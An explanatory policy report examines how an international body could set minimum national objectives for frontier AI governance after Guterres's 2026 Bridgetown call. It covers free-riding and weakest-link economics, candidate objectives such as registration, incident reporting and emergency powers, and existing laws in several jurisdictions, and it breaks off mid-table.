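# How an international body could set minimum national objectives for governing advanced AI

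## What it means for an international body to set minimum objectives for states

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to write, within a year, a common framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. He was speaking in Bridgetown at the close of an AI safety summit that the UN and the government of Barbados co-hosted.

Since 2023, people in AI policy have discussed having an international body set minimum objectives for states. The body would choose a few results that every state should reach in governing advanced AI, such as having a regulator with the power to inspect developers or an office that collects reports of AI accidents, and set a date for each. Each state would decide how to reach them. Each result is a minimum objective, and the full set is a common minimum, which states are free to exceed.

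### What Guterres asked for

Guterres called on member states to work out together how to manage the risks of AI, in a framework that rests on principles and includes countries from all over the world. He wanted "independent and credible oversight" to back it up (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). According to the UN's own news report, reprinted by allAfrica (2026), he said the framework should contain six things: shared safety measures, similar testing methods, clear standards and safeguards, a basic level of openness, independent experts to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models, and help for countries so that all of them can carry out the rest.

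At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for a framework within a year but set no date by which states must act under it. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) is therefore easy to misread, because it suggests that states should have working safeguards by November 2027. allAfrica reported that he also used milder wording at the summit, saying that states should "begin discussions". In September he had told the General Assembly that leaders should "work towards" the same framework. The passages quoted in Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) contain no date, so the deadline was new in Bridgetown.

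Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not see the work through. He intends to recommend that his successor pay particular attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told Goldberg that three meetings in 2027 could take the work forward: the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 in Manchester in December. The G20 meeting falls just after the one-year period ends.

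The addressees were governments. The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which had a wider audience. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants used it to urge governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has proposed a global fund for this, with a target of about three billion dollars in first pledges. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* pointed out that the hosts' declaration named no donors.

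Guterres's request has no legal force. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said three days before the summit, describing a framework that countries could use to build up their own safety infrastructure (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left military uses of AI off the agenda. The UN Charter gives the Secretary-General no power to legislate for governments, so Guterres could hardly have done more. He asked states to write something, and by Gill's description they could then choose whether to use it.

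"Oversight" could mean that outside experts test AI models, as the fifth item on the list suggests, or that they check whether governments have done what they agreed to do. Guterres did not specify which he meant in his Bridgetown appeal. A government that would accept tests of a company's model may be less willing to accept inspections of its own ministries.

### Objectives, minimums and legal force

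Incident reporting is a good example because nearly every proposal includes it. Suppose the body adopts this sentence: "By the end of 2028, every state can receive a report of a serious AI incident on its territory and pass it on to other states within three days."

An objective specifies a result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require each state to have a way to receive reports about advanced AI. A country with a good cybersecurity agency could give that agency the job, and a small island state could share an office with its neighbours. A detailed rule would also fix the method, for instance by specifying which ministry houses the office, how many people it employs and which form it uses. Detailed rules fit some countries badly, and they become outdated quickly in a field where the technology changes every few months. However, outsiders can easily check whether a state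 has followed them. With an objective, somebody has to judge whether reports actually get through, because a state can pass a law, open an office and appoint a director without ever receiving a report.

The sentence also sets a minimum. A state with a one-day limit exceeds the objective. Under a uniform standard, every state would need a three-day limit, so a stricter state would fail to comply just as a laxer one would. UN officials in Bridgetown firmly favored a minimum. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres said that the summit could strengthen national approaches without assuming a one-size-fits-all model. Gill told Goldberg that the plan was "not uniform global regulation", and that countries would make different choices while sharing some common features.

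But two of the features on Gill's list, common terminology and comparable evaluations, cannot work as floors. If one country counts every near miss as a serious incident and another counts only deaths, nobody can add their reports together. A state may report more than its neighbours do, but it gains nothing from using its own definition of "serious". Any common minimum will probably need a small uniform core of definitions and measurements, with floors built on top of it. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's delegate proposed a list that consists almost entirely of this core, under the name "minimal viable interoperability" (interoperability here means that one country can use another's results). It covers shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and test methods that work in many languages. Costa Rica wanted progress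 on all of these before the 2027 Dialogue, which makes this one of the few proposals from 2026 with both specific content and a target date.

The body can either recommend or prescribe an objective, and the same wording, such as the sentence about three days, can be used for both. It recommends an objective when it asks states to reach it without creating a legal duty. A state that ignores a recommendation has broken no law, though it may have to explain why it did so. The body prescribes an objective when it creates a legal duty to reach it, which it can do only if states have given it that power, usually by treaty.

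Whether an objective is binding and how detailed it is are separate choices. An international body can recommend something in minute detail or prescribe a result in general terms. People often confuse the two choices because "minimum" sounds soft and "prescribe" sounds detailed.

### Why states are the addressees

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them, such as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The term entered diplomacy with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which 28 governments and the European Union signed at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that they used it for any highly capable general-purpose model that can do a wide variety of tasks. A model at the frontier when the governments signed is far behind the frontier now, so an objective for "frontier models"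 will apply to different models each year unless the body attaches a measurable threshold.

A jurisdiction is a state or other territory with its own laws and regulators. Usually that is a country, but Hong Kong has its own courts and regulators, and the European Union makes AI law for all its members. Much of the difficulty in governing AI comes from the borders between jurisdictions. At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked whether a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. According to allAfrica, she said yes, and she also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. But the company would be in one jurisdiction and the bank in another. A Barbadian court could order the company to pay, but the money would be hard to collect if the company had no assets on the island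 and its home courts would not help.

An international body would set objectives for states rather than companies partly for legal reasons. International organisations mostly have states as members, and treaties bind the states that ratify them. Only a state can license a company on its territory, inspect it, fine it or shut it down. A national law also covers firms that do not exist yet, whereas a company's promise covers only that company, for as long as it keeps the promise. In September 2026 a group of American technology firms accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety at a meeting with President Trump, as Mediafax reported, but the code does not cover competitors that did not join. In the same month Guterres argued that protecting people from AI threats is the first responsibility of governments. "National action is essential," he said, in Business Standard's *UN chief urges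 AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*, and he called global coordination "also indispensable".

One objection to setting minimum objectives for states draws on Guterres's own remark in Bridgetown that power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". If he is right, a common minimum places the duty on the party that is losing power. Mottley replied that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in that concentration of power. Her reply seems right for the United States and China, where the leading developers are, but weaker for the other 190 or so UN members, which have hardly any frontier developers to regulate.

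The objectives would have to mean something else for those countries. Gill told Goldberg that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories. On this view, a country with no AI industry still needs to be able to test models from abroad and respond when something goes wrong. Many such countries cannot. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited in Global Issues. An objective that Germany could meet by adding a unit to an existing agency could require a poor country to create a new agency.

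### The working parts

Any arrangement of this kind needs six things: objectives, a decision about their legal force, dates, a way of checking what states have done, some consequence for those that fall short, and a body to run it. Guterres's call includes headings for the objectives and a date for the drafting. It mentions checking only in the phrase about oversight, and it does not yet specify any consequences or which body would run the arrangement.

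### Where the idea came from

In July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, UN Secretary-General Guterres backed a new UN body for the technology and pointed to the UN's work on nuclear energy, aviation safety and climate change. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that international norms should be flexible enough for countries to set their own national rules. CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023) reports both positions. Setting a common minimum is one way to satisfy both.

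Researchers were already working out what such a body might do. That same month Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement about the technology's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help states to put them into practice, and perhaps monitor whether they had.
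- A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, for countries that cannot build it themselves.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together, with plenty of computing power, to work on making AI safe.

The governance organisation is the relevant precursor here. It was meant both to set standards and to help states, and the last item on Guterres's list combines the same two roles. Ho and colleagues, who proposed the organisation, also worried that standards would struggle to keep up with such a fast-moving technology. A month after their paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a body that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of single companies.

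In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, signatories agreed to build risk-based policies in their own countries but set no minimum requirements for them. They noted that national approaches might differ.

In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Signatories of the meeting's statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, asked for an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt and carry out a minimal set of preparedness measures. Their three examples were registration, disclosure and tripwires. Registration means that a national authority knows which advanced models exist, and disclosure means that developers tell it what it needs to know about them. Tripwires are warning signs, set in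 advance, that require people to act once a model shows them.

This is the origin of the common minimum as the term is used here, meaning one short list of objectives that a single body sets for every state. The signatories wanted states to prepare regardless of how fast the technology developed. They saw the body as a first step and thought states would have to go further. They gave no dates and did not explain where the body would get the power to "ensure" anything.

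By February 2026 Guterres was making a similar case. "Without a common baseline, fragmentation wins," he said in Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026), and he warned of regions with incompatible policies and technical standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September Finland and Norway launched a call that, among other things, asked UN members to explore a new institution for frontier AI. The scientists in Venice had started with a body that they expected to hold states to the list, whereas Guterres, in Bridgetown, started with the list and let states decide who, if anyone, would enforce it.

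## Why states might need a common minimum

A government deciding how strictly to regulate its AI developers weighs the burden of the rules against the harm they prevent at home. It gives little weight to harm abroad, because foreigners do not vote, yet much of the harm from AI could fall there. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people anywhere can use a model over the internet, and that a thief can copy a trained model exactly, because it is only a set of files. Someone could also release a biological or chemical agent far from where an AI system helped to design it. So even a competent and well-informed government has reason to do less than the rest of the world would like.

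Scholefield, Martin and Barten's (2025) review of proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, lists two further reasons why researchers want international rules. Competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and monitoring AI hardware requires cooperation because its supply chain is global.

Whether every state needs to meet the same minimum still depends on how the efforts of different states combine. A few careful states might be enough, or a single careless one might make the efforts of 190 others useless.

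### Ten states that share a risk

Suppose that ten states each host AI developers, and that each has a 10% chance of a serious accident in any year. Safeguards cost a state 3 units a year and cut its chance of an accident to 2%. An accident in any one of the states costs all ten of them 10 units each. (These are illustrative numbers, not estimates.)

A state that acts alone lowers the risk by 8 percentage points. Since 8% of 10 units is 0.8, it gains 0.8 units and gives up 3, which leaves it 2.2 worse off. A government that considers only its own gains and losses will not act. But the other nine states also gain 0.8 each, so the world gains 8 units of safety in exchange for the 3 that one state gives up. If all ten states act, each gains 8, gives up 3 and ends up 5 ahead.

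| States with safeguards | Net yearly gain of each state inside the group | Yearly gain of each state outside | Net gain of all ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 45 |
| 10 | 5.0 | (none outside) | 50 |

A group breaks even at four members, but at every size the states outside do better than the states inside. A member that quits saves 3 units and gives up only 0.8, so it gains 2.2 as long as the others carry on. If one state leaves the full group of ten, its own gain rises from 5 to 7.2, while that of each of the other nine falls to 4.2. Economists call this free riding. Every remaining member has the same incentive to do it, so a minimum without consequences for quitting falls apart.

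The members could try to prevent this unravelling by threatening to drop their own safeguards if anyone leaves. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analysed a game of the same form and proved that such threats can hold everyone together only when the number of states is "small". In the example, if one state leaves a group of ten, the other nine still gain 4.2 each by continuing and would gain nothing by stopping, so their threat is not credible. In a group of four, the threat is credible because the three remaining states would lose 0.6 each if they continued. They would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 0.2. The unravelling can therefore halt at four members. Such a group secures 20 of the possible 50 units, and nearly all of that goes to the six states that have no safeguards.

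The number of states that will cooperate depends on the stakes. If the cost of safeguards rises from 3 units to 7.5, all ten states will stay in, because nine could no longer break even without the tenth. But each state then gains only half a unit. In Barrett's model, the world's 200 or so states can sustain full cooperation by themselves only when there is little to gain from it.

Later work on climate treaties mostly reaches the same conclusion. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes a standard model in which at most three countries join, and also finds that shallow agreements can attract more members than deep ones. This finding gives some support to a common minimum, which is shallow by design. If the body wants a demanding minimum in the ten-state world, however, it needs a penalty that leaves a quitting state more than 2.2 units worse off.

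Real states also differ in size, which can help. A state that would lose 40 units in an accident gains 3.2 units from its own safeguards, so it will adopt them whatever the others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, out of self-interest, but that great powers acting separately may also push each other into a race.

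### When one lax state is enough

In the example so far, each state's safeguards do some good regardless of what its neighbours do, but that assumption looks wrong for some AI risks.

Safety from a shared risk is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one state's benefit doesn't reduce another's. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) showed that the amount of a public good can be set by the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good), and not only by the sum of all contributions, as economists had assumed. Scott Barrett gave an example of each type in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases are additive. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it. The knowledge of how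 to make a polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because American researchers found it and the whole world used it.

In a variant of the ten-state example, the only change is that developers, or copies of their models, can move to whichever state has no safeguards and carry the whole risk with them. The nine states with safeguards then give up 3 units each and gain nothing. If the tenth state also adopts safeguards, each of the ten gains 8 units and gives up 3.

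A state no longer gains by leaving the full group, since it would save 3 units but lose 8 because its departure ruins the protection it was enjoying. However, no government will want to adopt safeguards first if it doubts that the others will follow, so the ten states can just as easily get stuck with none. They need assurance that others will act more than they need penalties. Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods like this one suffer less from undersupply than additive goods do. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) reports laboratory experiments, with people playing for shared rewards, which confirmed that free riding is lowest for weakest-link goods. Similarly, Barrett (2016) argues in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* that governments struggle to enforce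 agreements but find it relatively easy to coordinate. A public list of objectives with dates, and reliable news of who has met them, could provide much of that assurance even if the list had no legal force.

Even states that are willing to meet a common minimum may be unable to afford it. The campaign against smallpox cost about $100 million in international aid over roughly ten years and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, according to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. It still nearly failed, because some poor countries wanted to eradicate the disease but could not afford the work, and rich countries gave little more than they had to, although they stood to save large sums on vaccination. If an AI risk is a weakest-link risk, rich states would serve their own interests by paying for poor states' regulators.

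When states' efforts add up, four willing states can begin, and each new member makes everyone safer. Trager and colleagues want governments to consider starting with a small group like this and expanding it later. When safety depends on the weakest link, a group of nine states out of ten achieves nothing, so the body should aim from the outset to include every state, or at least every state to which the risk could move.

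### Which AI risks fit which case

Most everyday harm from AI is probably additive, so one state can reduce the total even if other states do nothing. If a state makes companies test the systems they sell for use in hospitals or banks, fewer of those systems fail, and its neighbours benefit too. A country that shuts down AI-assisted scammers also reduces the number of scams worldwide, though some scammers will move.

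Weakest-link risks are those where a single failure is enough to cause harm. If a model can substantially help someone build a biological weapon, a leak from one state can cause that harm even if nine others guard their copies well. Blomquist and colleagues put basic safety capabilities and monitoring in this category, and compare them with disease surveillance. They classify shared standards for assessing safety as an additive good, and technical breakthroughs, such as a method for proving that a system is safe, as a best-shot good. A common minimum can do little for best-shot goods, which depend mainly on a few well-funded laboratories and a way to share their findings.

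Open-weight models bring more risks closer to the weakest-link case. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the models, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Scholefield and colleagues note that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model, which also makes it easier to catch up with a closed model over time. So a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may later appear in one that anyone can download, unless the developers of open models withhold it.

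Safeguards on closed models may therefore only delay misuse. A government can make a developer monitor its users, but this does not help once people can run a similar model on their own computers. Trager and colleagues note that using an advanced model takes far less computing power than building one. People could therefore misuse such a model in almost any state, even though only a handful of states can produce one.

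That suggests setting two kinds of objectives for two different groups of states. Rules about training, securing and releasing frontier models have to cover every state whose developers could release a model near the frontier. There are few such states, but a group without both the United States and China would achieve little, whether or not the two governments want to join. Objectives about readiness, such as being able to receive a warning and respond to an attack, make sense for all states.

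### Competition between regulators

Even an additive risk can become more like a weakest-link one if strict rules drive developers abroad. Trager and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom in which states relax their rules to give their own firms an advantage. Blomquist and colleagues call it "regulatory flight" when developers move their activities to places with lighter rules. Environmental economists see the same problem with pollution. When a country cuts its emissions, its own industry's costs rise and some of the dirty production moves elsewhere.

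Even modest movement of risk between states can change the results. In the additive version of the ten-state example, if half of the risk that a state removes at home reappears in a state outside the group, each set of safeguards is worth 0.4 units to each state instead of 0.8. The group then needs eight members to break even instead of four, so a small coalition would leave its members worse off.

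The argument that there is a race to the bottom in AI is based on incentives, and Trager and colleagues do not measure how much of it happens in practice. A frontier developer cannot easily move its engineers, data centres and power supply, and it would still want to sell to customers in the country it left. But a company can influence regulation without moving. It can tell a minister that its next data centre will go to a country with looser rules, and the minister cannot easily tell whether it is bluffing. If all the plausible destinations apply the same minimum, the threat loses most of its force.

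Companies have reasons of their own to want common basic rules:

- They pay more when they have to tailor a product to each jurisdiction.
- Firms under strict rules would like their foreign competitors to face them too. Trager and colleagues think that this helps to explain why American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- A disaster at one firm can hurt them all. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, people in many countries turned against nuclear power, including plants that had nothing to do with those accidents.

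According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a company that sincerely wants to be careful cannot credibly promise its competitors that it will stay careful unless someone outside can enforce the promise. A common minimum would let the company spend money on safety with less fear that a rival will skip that spending and get ahead.

These benefits come mostly from uniformity, which a minimum only partly provides. A company that meets the minimum everywhere may still have to meet stricter rules in Europe. So companies may well support a minimum and then lobby to bar states from setting stricter rules.

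### Objections

The most obvious objection to a common minimum is that only a few states matter. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of 36 significant machine-learning systems released in 2022. Only ten countries had any, with 16 in the United States, 8 in Britain and 3 in China. Such counts go out of date quickly, as China's figure shows, but most countries are as far from the frontier as they were then. An objective such as "inspect your frontier developers" would have nothing to apply to in most of the world. A poor country could also use up money and skilled officials on an inspectorate with no developers to inspect. Similarly, a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their cooperation on climate policy to be necessary. Blomquist and colleagues also see a political risk. If AI safety becomes everybody's responsibility, the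 few states and companies that cause most of the danger may find it easier to avoid theirs.

Gill, the UN envoy, points out that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards. This answers the objection for a duty to be ready, but not for a duty to inspect. The duty to inspect should therefore start only when a state has a developer to inspect, while the duty to be ready should apply from the beginning.

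A minimum can also become the most that states are willing to do. Once a government has met the international list, companies can argue that stricter rules put them at a disadvantage, and a finance minister can ask why the country should pay for more than the list requires. A clause that lets states go further protects their legal right to do so, but it does not stop the lobbying. How serious this is depends on what states would have done without the minimum. In the ten-state example they would have done nothing, so even a low minimum is an improvement. The risk is greater for a jurisdiction that already has strict rules, such as the European Union, and its best protection is probably a minimum that rises over time.

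Others worry that early rules will make early mistakes hard to correct. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed give some reason for this worry. Many would regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but the lowest proposed threshold is 10²¹ operations and another is 10²⁵, ten thousand times as high. Some researchers think governments would have to revise such a threshold every couple of months. Tests of dangerous abilities are also immature, and in 2024 Britain's AI safety institute warned that such tests could not certify a system as safe. Writing a specific threshold or test into a treaty would therefore probably be a mistake.

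The objection is much weaker against objectives that specify a result. A state will need someone to receive incident reports whichever threshold turns out to be right. Waiting is also risky, since Blomquist and colleagues expect that adding safety measures will be far harder after powerful systems are in wide use. They also describe how nuclear, aviation and food safety grew from national rules into international ones, but accidents such as Three Mile Island drove much of that progress, so this history is weak support for waiting.

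Finally, states differ in their values and in how much risk they will accept. In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) suggests a treaty that would avoid contested values by covering only catastrophic risks and not mentioning human rights. This might get more signatures, but it would leave out discrimination and surveillance, which are already hurting people. Bayer concedes that even preventing a catastrophe involves a value judgment, because it can conflict with profit.

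States would still disagree about risk if the minimum omitted values. Many developing countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their growth, as they feared with limits on emissions. Suppose one of the ten states puts the cost of safeguards at 9 units instead of 3. It would refuse to join even if everyone else did, because it would gain only 8. If the risk is additive, the others should let it stay out, since its safeguards would cost 9 units and bring the whole world only 8. If the risk depends on the weakest link, the other nine would gain a total of 45 units if it joined, and could easily cover its loss of 1 unit.

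## What the objectives would require and how they could be measured

An international body could set seven minimum objectives for governing advanced AI: a competent authority, registration of frontier models, testing before release, incident reporting, security of model weights, oversight of large data centres, and emergency powers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for registration, and parts of most of the other objectives are now law in at least one jurisdiction.

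Every state needs an authority, incident reporting and emergency powers as part of its readiness. The other four objectives apply only in states that have a developer or a large data centre.

### Three licences

Trager and colleagues sketched much of this list in 2023, in the form of three licences that every state would issue:

- A licence for each frontier model. Before training a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), a firm would tell its regulator how it planned to train the model, with what data and on which hardware. The firm or a third party would assess the risks. The regulator would be able to check that the training really ran on the declared hardware, and would control access to the finished model.
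- A licence for each firm that trains such models. The firm would have to show that its systems were secure, that it followed guidance on sharing models and that it had obeyed the rules in the past.
- A licence for each data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The operator would account for every such chip it bought, protect models against theft, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. It could not sell computing power to unlicensed firms or for unlicensed projects.

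The data-centre licence would help regulators to check the other two. A firm that hides a training run still needs chips, so the regulator could compare the data-centre operator's records with the firm's own account. A firm could try to avoid this check by splitting a run among several sites with fewer than 1,000 chips each. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggested that regulators also consider the distance between sites and the speed of the connections between them.

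They offered both thresholds only as examples, and expected the one for models to move as algorithms improved. Both are now history. Legislators have set the threshold for models ten or a hundred times higher:

| Jurisdiction | Training computation | Duties begin | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations (2024 text of the AI Act) | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
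| South Korea | 10²⁶ or more, with further criteria | January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| California | More than 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

South Korea's further criteria include the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. California and New York also consider size, reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In New York, a young company with a frontier model but little revenue would have to report incidents but not publish a safety framework, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

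A high compute threshold spares small developers, but it exempts increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with slightly less than that in 2028 may well be more capable than one trained with slightly more in 2026, but only the older model would be covered.

### What each objective would ask of a state

To have a competent authority, a state must give some office the legal power to demand information, inspect developers, order changes and punish refusal. This need not require a new agency. California uses its emergency services agency, and New York placed its overseer, known as DIGIT, inside its financial regulator. Finding enough staff is harder. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the policy group Pour Demain's finding that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for its coming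 enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Few countries could hire that many specialists. Trager and colleagues propose letting a small state ask the international body to monitor firms on its behalf, while the state keeps the power to punish them.

Registration can apply to companies or to models. New York requires large developers to register their business names, their addresses and, if they are privately held, the names of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. They must renew the filing every two years, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Registering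 models is more useful for safety because the government learns of a model before anyone can use it. An objective that required only "registration" would let a state register companies but not models.

Laws in New York and Illinois do not appear to require outside testing of a model before release. In New York, a large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk and stating how far outside evaluators were involved. If none were involved, the developer could apparently comply by saying so. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but the auditors will check whether the company complies with the law rather than test the model.

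Some governments have built the capacity to test AI systems but have not made testing compulsory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has published findings from research on more than 30 frontier systems. New York has opened a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems independently, with $55 million in donations and capital (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). A workable objective might bar developers from releasing a model above the threshold until someone outside the company has tested it and the regulator has seen the results, though most states would have to rely on another country's testers.

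For incident reporting, a state needs an office that takes reports, a legal duty on companies to send them and a way to warn others. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident after they determine, or have enough information to reasonably believe, that one has happened. If lives are in imminent danger, they must also alert the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. The public can report suspected incidents too (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). California allows 15 days, with the same 24-hour limit when lives are in imminent danger (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

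Even an authority with strong powers may know little about incidents. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent ones, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With a complete reporting system, the Commission would already have had this information.

Model weights are a model's trained parameters, stored in files that a thief could copy. New York and California require large developers to publish a description of how they secure the weights of unreleased models. New York can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But neither law sets a level of security that every company must reach, so a company that describes modest precautions and keeps to them may well comply. A minimum objective would name the kind of attacker the defences must withstand, such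 as a well-funded criminal group, and the state would test them by hiring people to attempt a break-in.

None of the jurisdictions in the table has included Trager and colleagues' data-centre licence in its frontier rules, which place duties on AI companies. To meet a licensing objective, a state would need to know where its large data centres are, who owns them and who rents them. It could compare the operators' accounts with chipmakers' sales records. This objective would bind a different group of states from the others on the list, because a country with cheap electricity may host large data centres but have no frontier developers.

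Emergency powers let a government restrict or stop a model quickly. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 it can also issue fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). South Korea's ministry can issue suspension and corrective orders. Neither power would do much about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A country without developers would need a different power, such as Mottley's "kill switch" to cut off access from its own territory, and would have to practise using it. The useful measure is the number of hours between a minister's decision and the model becoming unavailable.

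### How much of this is already law

Existing rules overlap most for a few very big companies. A large American developer that sells in Europe, New York and California must assess catastrophic risks, publish a plan for managing them and tell at least one authority about serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). South Korea requires operators of the largest systems to have a risk management plan and measures to protect users (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). An international body that asked for these things would mostly be asking other states to copy rules that leading developers already follow.

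The American part of this common ground comes from individual states. In *United States*, Tam describes the federal approach as largely voluntary, with a framework for cybersecurity evaluations and a White House accord with industry. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports, tests before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Congress had passed none of them by late November 2026. This matters because an international body would address its objectives to the United States, and a state such as California cannot commit the federal government to them.

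China regulates AI by type of service. The World Internet Conference lists separate measures on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, systems that imitate human interaction, and agents. The 2023 generative AI measures required providers of services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. These requirements resemble registration and testing before release, but they depend on a service's capacity to influence the public rather than the computation behind the model. A minimum objective based on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fit American law well but Chinese law poorly. An objective that specifies a result, such as "the government knows of each frontier model before its release", could suit both.

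Elsewhere the rules are often softer. Japan has a law to promote AI and guidelines for business, and Singapore has run a testing programme for generative AI since 2023. Officials quoted in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) said South Korea was the first country with legal safety duties for frontier AI. Within eight months, a group of Korean lawmakers had called the country's law insufficient for high-risk models and proposed that the state designate and manage such models itself (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*).

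Most of these laws also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. The means of checking are the less developed part of this approach. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European policy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell made the same complaint about the EU, writing that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

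### How prepared 24 countries are

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published the fullest attempt so far to measure national preparation. It assessed 24 countries using evidence available at the end of August. Thirteen were high-income, including the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Germany. Eight were upper-middle-income, including China, Brazil and Indonesia, and the other three were Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

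The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators, which they broke down into 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether an official channel for AI incidents exists. They placed each country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D, from highest to lowest) for each indicator. A country could reach a tier only by having the specific combination of facts that tier required, not by accumulating points. The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

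| Dimension | Share of assessments in tier S or A | Most widespread indicator | Least widespread indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Spotting and monitoring risks (16) | Registering systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies (6) |
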